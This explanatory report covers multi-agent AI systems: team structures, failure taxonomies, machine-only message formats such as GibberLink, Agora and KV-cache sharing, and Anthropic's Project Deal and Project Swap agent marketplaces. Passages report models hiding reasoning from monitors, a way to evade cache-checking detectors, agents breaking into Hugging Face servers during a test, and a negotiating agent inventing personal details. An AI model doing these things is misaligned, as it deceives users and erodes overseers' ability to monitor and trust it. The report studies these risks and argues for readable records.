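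Every kind of team did badly at crafting in Minecraft. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team with a lead agent assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and messages between the agents used up tokens they needed for reasoning.

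Adding agents made almost no difference overall, with an average change of −0.3% across all six benchmarks and all four kinds of team. Small individual differences in the table don't mean much. For fixing software and command-line work, each model attempted only 20 tasks per structure, so the typical margin of error is about ±20 percentage points.

In web research, with an equal budget, adding a lead agent made almost no difference, and a decentralised team gained 9.2%. This fits Anthropic's own finding that token use explains most of the variation on a similar test. For web research, a team may mainly be a practical way to use more tokens than one context window can hold. That can still be worth paying for, but the study's budget was too small to test it. The gain in finance is better evidence that teamwork itself helps, because the single agent had the same budget.

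Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents helps little or makes results worse. They call this their most robust finding, but the effect that held up best in their statistical tests was a different one, roughly that a single agent's score on a task also predicts how well teams do on it. The evidence for the 45% rule weakened when they corrected for testing many effects at once. A low score alone doesn't justify using a team. Single agents scored below 45% on three of the benchmarks, but teams with a lead agent did substantially better on only one of them.

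Their statistical model picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations they held back for testing, but it was much worse at predicting success rates on a benchmark that wasn't used to fit it. It is therefore more useful for choosing a structure for familiar work than for forecasting how well a team will do on something new.

Larger teams need many more turns. The study's formula for a system of n agents is

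turns ≈ 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, while a single agent took 7.2 on average. Kim and colleagues conclude that, on a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little for reasoning. The best size varied, though, and one older Google model did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents building applications, found that teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent. The total bill still rose with team size, so eight is not necessarily the best value for the user.

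The models in the 2025 study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. Kim and colleagues checked their predictions on some newer models and found them reasonably accurate, but they tested only web research. Stronger models will score above 45% on more tasks, so by the rule of thumb teams should be useful less often. But stronger models may also be better at delegating, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison to see which effect is larger.

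### How errors spread through a team

The study used the tokens in the agents' records to estimate error amplification, meaning how much extra work coordination failures caused. Compared with a single agent, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and teams with a lead agent 4.4 times. The figure for independent teams does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

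The effect on final answers was far smaller. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of the time and independent teams 63.0%, or 1.18 times as often. Teams with a lead agent failed 53.7% of the time, almost the same as single agents. Once Kim and colleagues took other features of the teams into account, amplification had no clear overall effect on performance.

The order of the structures still makes sense, because a lead agent can compare reports and reject one, while an independent team has no agent checking for mistakes before they reach the final answer. In 15.8 to 25.2% of cases in the single-agent baseline, the agent forgot or left out something established earlier. With a lead agent, the rate was 8.3%. This is evidence against the strongest version of Yan's objection, since a good lead agent can apparently preserve context as well as lose it. Hybrid teams had the most trouble coordinating.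 They misread messages, clashed over who should do what or lost track of the shared state in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for teams with only a lead agent.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases involving forecasting agents. In one, agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority gave way. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are only individual cases, but they show why more discussion does not always improve checking.

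### Failures in recorded runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked at failures directly. They developed a list of 14 types with the help of six expert annotators, and a language model then used the list to label 1,642 recorded runs from seven systems. The failures fall into three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores the task or repeats a finished step |
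| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent doesn't ask about an unclear request or ignores another's input |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | An agent stops too early or approves a wrong answer |

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) breaks these groups down further, with the same total for misalignment. Repeating a finished step accounts for 15.7% of failures and ignoring the task for 11.8%. Agents seem to withhold information from each other (0.8%) much less often than they fail to ask for clarification (6.8%).

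These shares don't show how much harm teamwork does, because Cemri and colleagues classified failures in teams without comparing them with failures of single agents. A single agent can also repeat a step, drift off the task or approve a wrong answer. Most of the runs used models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the proportions may well be different now. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the list to three newer models and found that approving a wrong result best separated failed runs from successful ones, so somebody still has to check the work carefully, even if agents now follow instructions better.

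A shared principal rules out some problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares this list with the failures of agents that serve different principals and keep their information private. Those agents may never discover that another agent could help, or may choose one because of how its description is worded. Other failures occur in both settings, such as delegating work and then not using the result.

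### Two tasks with numbers

Suppose finding the board members of one company takes two minutes and 10,000 tokens. A single agent covering all 65 companies needs 130 minutes and 650,000 tokens, more than three times the capacity of a 200,000-token context window. Five subagents working in parallel, with 13 companies each, need 26 minutes and 130,000 tokens each, which fits in the window. If the lead agent takes two minutes to plan and five to combine the lists, the whole job takes 33 minutes, about a quarter of the time. If each subagent returns a list of 2,000 tokens, the lead agent reads only 10,000 tokens. A mistake about one company doesn't affect the other 64 entries.

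*The Code Agent Orchestra*, by Osmani, uses a program for saving bookmarks as an example of a task with dependent steps. One subagent builds the database while another writes the rules for what users can enter. A third reads both reports, then builds the part that receives requests from other software. Suppose each part takes 10 minutes. A single agent needs 30 minutes, but the team needs only 20 because the first two parts run at the same time. If briefing the subagents and combining their work adds three minutes, the team still finishes seven minutes sooner.

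However, the database and the rules have to agree on questions that the briefs may not mention, such as whether a user can save the same address twice. Suppose a conflict means redoing one of these parts and the third part, which adds 20 minutes. If the chance of a conflict is p, the team takes 23 + 20p minutes on average, so it is faster than the single agent only if p is below 35%. If the rules can't be written until the database is finished, nothing runs in parallel. The team then needs 33 minutes even without a conflict, so the single agent is the better choice.

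### When a subagent should report to the user

A subagent should usually report to the lead agent, which knows the whole task, can compare the report with those of other subagents and can often answer a question from what the user has already said. In the jxnl.co interview, Yan argues that the user should deal with a single decision maker. If five subagents each asked the user about the same ambiguous instruction, the user would have to answer five times and might answer inconsistently.

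Some questions still have to go to the user, such as questions about an unstated preference, a cost outside the agreed budget or an irreversible deletion. The subagent can pause, much like an A2A task that requires input, while the lead agent passes on the question. The lead agent should include the subagent's wording and evidence, because a summary might leave out an important detail. The lead agent also can't grant a permission it doesn't have. In Anthropic's Claude Code, built-in subagents follow the main conversation's permission rules, so delegating a forbidden action doesn't make it allowed.

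Direct contact between subagents and the user makes sense when the lead agent may be the problem. Suppose a subagent checking a program for security holes finds a password that anyone can read, but the lead agent reports no serious issues in its summary. The user needs a way to see the original finding. Cognition gives each managed Devin its own link, where the user can inspect its work or message it. But a user who corrects one subagent directly creates the problem Yan warned about, in which one agent has information the others lack. The product should therefore copy the correction to the lead agent, which can pass it to any other subagents it affects.

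## Messages that people cannot read

Most agents write to each other in ordinary language, even when no person will read it. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) describes it as the only medium that deployed multi-agent systems use to coordinate. That overlooks the structured data that A2A can carry, but free text does seem to be the default. It is slow, because a model writes it one token at a time, and it can be ambiguous. A format made for machines could avoid both problems, but people might be unable to follow the exchange.

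### GibberLink

The best-known demonstration of agents abandoning speech came from a London hackathon in 2025, where Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko connected two voice agents built with software from the AI voice company ElevenLabs. According to ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?*, one agent was told to book a hotel room for a wedding, and the other acted as the hotel's booking system. They began in spoken English. When the caller mentioned that it was an AI agent, the hotel's agent asked about switching to GibberLink, and the rest of the call sounded like two dial-up modems.

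People had set up the switch beforehand. Both agents had a tool for changing to sound signals and instructions to do so if they believed the other was an AI. Nobody had told either agent that the other was one. *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the tool's two conditions: the agent had to realise that it was talking to an AI, and the other side had to confirm the switch. Calling the tool ended the voice call and started ggwave, an existing open-source program that encodes data as tones. The same language models then continued the conversation.

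The models were therefore still writing ordinary text about guest numbers and dates, and parts of it appeared on the devices' screens. Anyone can decode the messages by playing the video to ggwave's web demo. GibberLink changed only how the text was sent, much as Morse code does with English, so it isn't a new language with its own words or grammar.

A member of ElevenLabs' staff called the method "80% more efficient", but the company's article gives no timings. The method saves the work of generating and recognising speech, but each model still has to write every message and read every reply. Ambiguous phrases such as "next Friday" also remain ambiguous, even when they are transmitted perfectly. Sound is useful only because the agents met on a phone call, and over an internet connection they could send the text instead.

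Agents can develop something closer to a private language when they have a reason to be brief. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes GlossoGen, a platform for experiments on this. In one scenario, a stranger describes a sick alien's symptoms to a distant doctor, and the alien gets worse the longer they talk. In another, a "spot the differences" game, the agents drifted away from English. Nobody chose this shorthand in advance, so there is no ready-made decoder for it, as there is for GibberLink.

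### Agora and negotiated routines

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes Agora, a system designed so that agents give up free text only where they can replace it with something precise. Agents use natural language for rare requests. For frequent ones, they agree on a data format and write small programs, called routines, to handle it.

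In one example, an agent for a London tour company asks a weather service's agent for forecasts. At first it asks in English, and the weather agent's model reads the question, queries a database and writes a reply. Once this becomes expensive, the two agents negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of the format for their messages. Each request will contain a location and a date, and each reply will contain the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres and one of four words for the weather. Each agent's model then writes a routine for its own side, and from then on the routines exchange the data without running either model.

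Every request includes the document's hash, a short string computed from its text, which the receiver uses to find its routine for that document. A receiver that has no routine can download the document, check it against the hash, and have its model either answer the request or write a routine. Other agents can reuse the document, and no central body has to assign names to formats. If a routine fails, the agents return to natural language. In Smith's Contract Net, people had to write a vocabulary for each new domain, whereas in Agora the models do this.

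Negotiating the weather format and writing the routines cost $0.043 in model use, compared with an average of $0.020 for one exchange in English, so the routines paid for themselves by the third request. Marro and colleagues also ran a network of 85 assistants and 15 services, such as hotels, taxis and restaurants. A thousand varied requests cost $36.23 in natural language and $7.67 with Agora, a saving of 79%. The saving was still growing when the test ended, because the agents were sharing more and more documents. These figures don't show whether the routines made more mistakes than the models. The hash proves that both sides have the same document, but they could still interpret it differently.

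### The cost of 10,000 requests

Suppose the tour company needs 10,000 forecasts. At the prices in the weather example, free text costs 10,000 × $0.020 = $200. Assume that a programmer needs four hours, at $75 an hour, to design a fixed format and write the software for both sides. Assume also that the negotiated routine fails on 2% of requests, which the agents then handle in English.

| Format | Set-up | Running cost | Total |
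|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| Fixed format written by a programmer | $300 | About $0 | $300 |
| Negotiated routine | $0.04 | $4 | $4 |

On these assumptions, the fixed format becomes cheaper than free text only after 15,000 requests. If the weather service already has a suitable API, most of the set-up cost disappears and the agents have little reason to negotiate.

The negotiated routine looks far cheaper than either, but the table leaves out the cost of errors. A model that reads each request afresh might occasionally confuse Celsius with Fahrenheit, while a routine with that mistake in it would get all 10,000 forecasts wrong. Paying a programmer for an hour to read the protocol document and test the routines would bring the total to $79, still well below the $200 for free text. These figures use 2024 model prices. If models cost a tenth as much, free text would come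 to $20, and the check would be worth paying for only if it prevented costly enough errors.

### Passing a model's internal state

Agora's documents and data are still text. Fu, Min and colleagues tried to avoid text by passing part of one model's working state directly to another (*Cache-to-Cache*, 2025).

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes two lists of numbers for every token, called the key and the value. The key helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value holds the information that later tokens can take from it. The model stores both in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. After the model has read a question, the cache works somewhat like a set of notes on it, in a form that other models can't normally use.

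In Cache-to-Cache, two models read the same question. A separate neural network, the fuser, then combines the cache of one model (the sharer) with that of the other (the receiver), which writes the answer. At layer n of the receiver, the calculation is

new cacheₙ = Rₙ + Fₙ(Rₙ, Sₘ)

Rₙ is the receiver's own cache, Sₘ is the sharer's cache at the matching layer, and Fₙ is the fuser. The two models represent the same sentence differently, so the fuser has to project the sharer's cache into the receiver's representation. A learned switch turns off the addition at layers where it doesn't help. Fu and colleagues train only the fuser and leave both models unchanged.

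Most of the experiments used a very small receiver, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On four multiple-choice tests, the receiver averaged 37.0% alone, 42.6% with written advice from a sharer of similar size, and 48.0% with that sharer's cache. Across three different sharers, the cache beat text by 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points. It was also about 2.5 times as fast on average. In one test, a text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds, of which the sharer spent 1,312 writing 80 tokens. The cache exchange took 445 milliseconds, including 90 for the fuser.

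It is less clear that the models were exchanging information. When Fu and colleagues used a second copy of the receiver as the sharer, the average was still 46.4%, so most of the gain didn't depend on information from a different model. The fuser had 478 million parameters, nearly as many as the receiver, and training it may account for much of the improvement. Training the receiver on the same data raised the average only to 41.5%, so the method does add something beyond that training.

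### Successors and an audit

In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Zou, Qiu and colleagues describe LatentMAS, which needs no fuser because all the agents run on the same model. Each agent reasons by feeding its internal state back into itself instead of writing words, then passes its whole cache to the next agent. Only the last agent writes text. They report that LatentMAS was four times as fast as a team of agents that used text, produced at least 70% fewer output tokens, and had up to 14.6% higher accuracy.

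Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether such caches really carry information. The sending agent saw four made-up facts, and the receiving agent had to answer a multiple-choice question about one of them. In some trials they replaced the cache with one from a different question. These are the average scores over three runs of 500 questions for LatentMAS, Cache-to-Cache and KVComm, which passes only some of the layers:

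| System | Correct cache | Cache from another question |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 23% |

LatentMAS passed on all the private facts, and the released version of Cache-to-Cache passed on nothing that the test could detect. But LatentMAS's advantage on ordinary benchmarks may have little to do with the content of its messages. On school mathematics and science questions, which the receiver could answer alone, swapping in the wrong cache made almost no difference to most of the models. On medical questions, a blank cache lowered scores by 14.7 percentage points, while a cache from another question lowered them by only 0.4. The receiver apparently benefited from having a well-formed cache, regardless of its content.

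Newer methods are for agents that have read different things. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) send a compressed summary of what the receiver lacks, using an adapter about 4% of the size of Cache-to-Cache's fuser. In early experiments, this was 8.5 times as fast as communicating in text. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needs no trained adapter, but the two models' caches must have the same shape. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends less data by sharing only one layer's state.

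Full caches are large. For one mid-sized model, each token takes up 144 kibibytes, so an agent that has read 40,000 tokens would have to send about 5.9 gigabytes. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes CacheBack, a method that uses the receiver's question to choose which parts of the cache to send. In a test, three agents read different Wikipedia pages and a fourth combined the evidence. Accuracy was 40.7% with written reports and 55.3% with CacheBack, and the median time fell from 612 to 192 seconds. The test had only 50 questions, and the agents in the text version wrote reports instead of quoting their sources. CacheBack can also send the selected source passages as token numbers, which software can turn back into words. Some of its advantage may therefore come from passing on the original evidence, which agents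 could also do in readable text.

### Which format suits which exchange

The formats differ mainly in how they deal with surprises and in who can check them.

| Format | Cost per message | Unexpected requests | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | High | Can handle them | People |
| Fixed data format | Very low | Rejects them | Software |
| Negotiated routine | Very low after set-up | Returns to free text | Software, and people who read the document |
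| Internal state | Little or no writing, but large transfers | Can carry them | Nobody without special tools |

*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 methods, concludes that sharing internal states suits closely linked agents with compatible models when speed matters and the user doesn't need to see the message. Text is better for exchanges between organisations or where people need to oversee the work. Sharing internal states is therefore plausible for a lead agent and its subagents, but a poor choice for the traveller's assistant and the hotel's agent. These methods generally require access to both models' internals, which many companies don't give to outsiders.

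These messages could also reveal too much. Fu and colleagues suggest that caches could improve privacy because the agents exchange no explicit text. But the facts that LatentMAS passed on so completely were ones only the sender had seen. If the traveller's assistant sent its whole cache, it might also reveal that she would pay 40 euros more for a quiet room.

Tools for checking caches are at an early stage. *KVMARK* (2026) adds a watermark to detect whether someone altered a cache in transit, but the watermark doesn't show what the cache contains. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, trained a small model to read facts from a cache and compare them with the sender's public statement. In an artificial test, the model caught 93.1% of substituted messages with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, or about 500 false alarms per 10,000 honest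 messages. The model reads only a compressed version of the cache, so an attacker could hide changes in the part that the compression discards.

### The case for a readable record

Schmidt Sciences gives three reasons to keep messages readable. People can look for cheating or collusion, trace how a group of agents reached an answer, and take over from an agent partway through a task. The last reason matters even if nobody suspects the agents of wrongdoing. For example, a hotel clerk who has to fix a booking needs to know what the agents have already agreed.

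Investigators rely on readable text too. During a security test in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, according to *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (Eadicicco, 2026). Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, worries that future investigators might have only numbers to examine.

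However, even a clear, polite transcript may omit the real reason for an agent's choice. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, and did so without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although the tests don't show how often they do so in normal use.

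An agent's words may not reflect the calculation that produced them, but this is a stronger objection to relying on its account of its reasoning than to keeping its messages. If a hotel's agent writes "We can waive the fee", a traveller can use that sentence in a dispute whatever calculation produced it. Somebody reading one transcript probably won't notice that the agent steers guests towards expensive rooms, but could find the pattern by comparing several hundred.

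Adding a written summary to a cache doesn't give the same protection, because the receiver may act on something in the cache that the summary leaves out. Agents should send the terms of a promise or a price as text or structured data, and the receiver should act only on that text or data.

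## Anthropic's employee marketplaces: Project Deal and Project Swap

Readable messages do little for a principal who sees them only after the deal is done. That was the employees' position in a week-long market that Anthropic ran among its staff in December 2025. Agents negotiated in plain English to trade the belongings of 69 employees, and no person approved any of the deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, reports the results. Earlier economic research on bargaining agents had tended to use imaginary goods or product databases, but these employees had to hand over whatever their agents sold.

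### How the market worked

Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than 10 minutes, asking what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's standing instructions. Each volunteer also had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave them a gift card for that amount, plus what they had earned from sales and minus what they had spent.

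The market ran in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The software gave agents turns at random, and an agent could use its turn to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Agents had no set procedure for negotiating. They couldn't ask their principals anything once trading began, so the market had no equivalent of A2A's "input required" state. Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world.

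Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In Runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know that only the deals in Run A counted, or that the runs used different models. After trading ended, they saw their results from all four runs and rated them in a survey. They then learned which run was real and met to exchange the goods.

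In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The interviews took a total of at most 690 minutes, so people spent less than four minutes per deal before the handover. A seller on a classified site could easily spend longer answering messages about one lamp. In the survey, 46% of respondents said they would pay for such a service.

Some of the trades would have been hard to fit into a form. One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and another employee's agent accepted after a long discussion. During the discussion, one agent apologised for a late reply and falsely said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was role-playing a person chatting online. The employees and the dog still enjoyed their day, but an agent that makes up personal details might also make up facts that matter to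 a buyer, such as a used car's service history.

### The folding bike

Celine, a participant, had a folding bike to sell that was about ten years old and needed repairs. Rowan, another participant, wanted any kind of bike and had told Claude to negotiate like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

In a run where Rowan and Celine both had Opus, Rowan's agent mentioned in a mournful advertisement that it had up to $100 to spend. Celine's agent replied that it had a bike and suggested about $75. Rowan's agent pointed out the faults with the tyres and the latch and offered $55. Celine's agent proposed $65, and Rowan's agent accepted. In another run, Celine had Haiku, and her agent sold Rowan the same bike for $38.

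Rowan got the bike both times, so the surplus, or total gain from the deal, was the same. Suppose Celine would have accepted $30 and Rowan would have paid $80, which makes the surplus $50. At $65, Celine gets $35 of it and Rowan gets $15. At $38, Celine gets $8 and Rowan gets $42. The weaker agent cost Celine $27, which Rowan gained.

The bike is an extreme case, chosen to illustrate the point. A lab-grown ruby shows more of how such a gap can arise. Opus asked $60, several agents bid, and the ruby sold for $65. Haiku asked $40 and accepted $35 after a buyer haggled. Much of the $30 gap was therefore already present in the opening asking prices.

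### Opus against Haiku

To measure the average effect, Anthropic mostly compared the same participant or item across runs. This matters because somebody with good ski equipment will do better than somebody with old cables, whichever model represents them.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
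| Price of items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku in the other | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
| Price when selling, allowing for the buyer's model | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying, allowing for the seller's model | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, every difference is statistically significant except the one in the chance of selling an item.

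These effects are large for a market where the median price was $12 and the mean $20.05. The agents made 782 deals across the four runs, or about 5.7 per participant per run, counting both purchases and sales. Two extra deals are therefore an increase of roughly a third. Better prices on all 5.7 deals would be worth about $15 to an average participant.

The two price effects nearly cancel when both sides have the same model. Take an item that two Haiku agents would trade for $20:

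| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Expected price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $20.00 |
| Opus | Haiku | $22.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | $17.55 |
| Opus | Opus | $20.23 |

A participant therefore loses money when their agent is weaker than the counterpart's. If both agents were equally weak, the price would be about the same as if both were strong. If everyone upgraded, the price advantage would disappear, but everyone would be paying for the better model. Bargaining tests outside Anthropic have also found that stronger models get better terms.

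The raw mean price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated $2.45 effect of the buyer's model, but the averages cover different goods, so some of the gap may be due to Haiku agents buying more expensive things. Anthropic also warns that the adjusted estimates could be too high. It assigned the models at random, but the agents chose which deals to make, and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

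It is less clear whether better agents create more trade overall. Some of the two extra deals per Opus user could be deals that a Haiku user would otherwise have made, since both were competing for the same goods. Run A, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three runs averaged 199. One of those three was also all Opus, so Run A's lower count doesn't show that stronger agents reduce trade, but it is no reason to assume that they increase it.

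### Why the losing side didn't notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so 4 meant fair to both. Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals averaged 4.06. Participants were 0.22 points more satisfied with Opus's deals on a seven-point scale, but that difference could easily be chance.

The bike sale suggests why. Celine would be better off selling at either price than keeping the bike, and $38 is a believable price for a broken one. People can tell whether a deal beats having no deal, but they rarely know what a better negotiator would have got for them. The survey at least showed participants their results from all four runs, while someone with a single agent in a real market would see only one price.

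The average fairness ratings, which were near 4 for both models, also don't show whether individual deals were fair. The average would still be 4 if participants thought half the deals heavily favoured the seller and the other half favoured the buyer just as heavily.

Participants also ranked their four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. Twenty-eight of those who answered had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. That is a reasonable summary of the survey, but 28 people are too few to show that nobody noticed. At least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus run for the result to be statistically significant by the usual test, so a moderate preference for Opus would probably have gone undetected.

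The more secure conclusion is that satisfaction is a poor way to monitor an agent's bargaining. In Project Deal, prices differed clearly between the models, but satisfaction scores didn't. A company that checked on its agents only by asking customers whether they were happy would have missed the price difference. Finding it requires comparing prices for similar goods across many customers, which one customer can't do alone.

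### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants told Claude to bargain hard. Brian, for example, wanted his agent to start with very low offers. Mark asked for the opposite because he would be trading with colleagues and didn't want them to think of him as a haggler. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more on average, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Adjusting for asking prices reduced the gap to about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, a difference well within the range of chance. Aggressive sellers' items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance.

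Anthropic concludes that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions, but its results support a weaker version of this claim. The published p-value for aggressive buyers implies a margin of error of nearly $4 either way, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as $3.30, more than the $2.45 they saved by having Opus. The estimated effects on the chance of selling an item are also close, at 5.2 percentage points for aggressive instructions and 6.6 for Opus, and neither was statistically significant. The experiment measured the effect of the model more precisely because it assigned models at random and could compare the same person with both. People chose their own instructions, so aggressive sellers may also have had different goods from polite ones.

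Anthropic also argues that the null result can't simply mean Claude ignored its instructions, because Rowan's agent stayed in character as a cowboy throughout. However, talking like a cowboy is easier than negotiating well. An agent could open with a rude offer, as asked, and then settle at the same price it would have reached politely. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

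### The duplicate snowboard

One participant arrived at the exchange to collect his new snowboard and found that it was the same model as the one he already owned. His agent had matched his taste very well but had no record that he owned that model, presumably because the interview never covered his possessions.

Better bargaining wouldn't have prevented this. It would only have bought him the second snowboard for less. A person would have spotted the problem at once, and the agent could have avoided it by asking one question, but the rules didn't let it ask. Approving each deal beforehand wouldn't have taken long. The 186 deals had 372 sides, which averaged 5.4 per participant. At 30 seconds per approval, that is less than three minutes each over the week. The harder problem is that a good offer might go to someone else while an agent waits for an answer.

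This one amusing purchase doesn't show how often agents misjudged what people wanted. Anthropic had no good way to measure that in Project Deal because it had no independent record of how much each participant valued each item. It collected such a record in a second experiment.

### Project Swap

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each person's agent then took this information to an open trading floor, where it pitched the book, haggled with other people's agents and made deals. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy that summer.

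The participants also ranked ten books according to their own interests, and Anthropic compared these rankings with the ones their agents produced. The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their principals did.

Anthropic calls 61% agreement surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Ten books make 45 pairs, of which an agent would get about 22.5 right by guessing. At 61%, it gets about 27.5 right, or five more. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, this comes to 0.22. That is a real improvement on guessing, but the agent still gets roughly two in five pairs wrong. Perfect agreement may not be a realistic target, since people might well rank some of the same unread books differently a week later.

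The agents then traded well given what they knew. The market still fell short of what it could have achieved, and Anthropic found that most of the loss came from the agents' lack of information about the participants, and a smaller part from poor trading.

Good trading can still produce a bad allocation. In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe divide a thriller, a history and a cookbook so that each takes home one book. A first choice is worth three points, a second choice two and a third choice one.

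| Person | Actual order of preference | Order the agent believes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Thriller, history, cookbook | History, thriller, cookbook |
| Ben | History, cookbook, thriller | Cookbook, history, thriller |
| Chloe | Cookbook, thriller, history | Cookbook, thriller, history |

The best possible allocation gives everyone their first choice, for a total of nine points. The agents instead choose the allocation that scores highest on their beliefs about what each person wants. They give Ana the history, Ben the cookbook and Chloe the thriller, which they would score as 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. But everyone actually receives their second choice, so the true total is six. The agents ranked seven of the nine pairs correctly, or 78%, and still lost a third of the possible value. Chloe lost out even though her own agent had her preferences exactly right, because the other two agents' mistakes sent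 the cookbook, her first choice, to Ben.

Anyone who wants better results from such a market should therefore start by improving the interview. The agent could ask what the person it represents has read recently, or suggest two or three specific titles to them before it commits. Either would take more of the person's time, and at some point it would be quicker for people to look at the table of books and choose for themselves.

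The result also weakens the case for haggling. If agents know what their principals want, a central program can allocate the books without any conversation. In one method economists have used since the 1970s, each person points to the owner of the book they like best. Whenever the pointing forms a loop, the people in it trade and leave, and the rest point again. At the end, no further swaps could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. This method would suffer from bad information just as the agents did, but it wouldn't need hundreds of messages. On this evidence, the agents may be most useful for turning a vague chat into a ranking. Free-form negotiation is easier to justify in a market like Project Deal, where people traded all sorts of goods, and a day with a dog, at different prices.

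Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. Again, the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's null result, because this time the experimenters themselves varied the instructions and could compare results for the same books and the same people. Repetition also evens out lucky and unlucky trades. But it adds no new participants, so it can't show whether the pattern would hold for people who have different tastes or are worse at describing them.

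### What the experiments leave open

All the participants worked for Anthropic, and those in Project Deal had volunteered. They are unusually comfortable with agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that by August 2026 agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by a person. The 46% who said they would pay for the service are therefore no guide to whether the public would, especially as only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey. Colleagues are also likely to describe their goods honestly and deliver them, because they will see each other again at work. So neither experiment can show how agents would cope with sellers who lie about their goods or never deliver them.

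The stakes were low too. A typical item cost $12, and Project Deal's participants were spending a budget from Anthropic. People who let an agent buy ping-pong balls without asking may still want to approve the purchase of a car. Opus earned sellers an extra $2.68 on items with a mean price of $20, or about 13%, but it wouldn't necessarily earn them an extra $2,000 on a $15,000 car. Buyers and sellers of cars can look up typical prices, and they have more reason to walk away from a bad offer.

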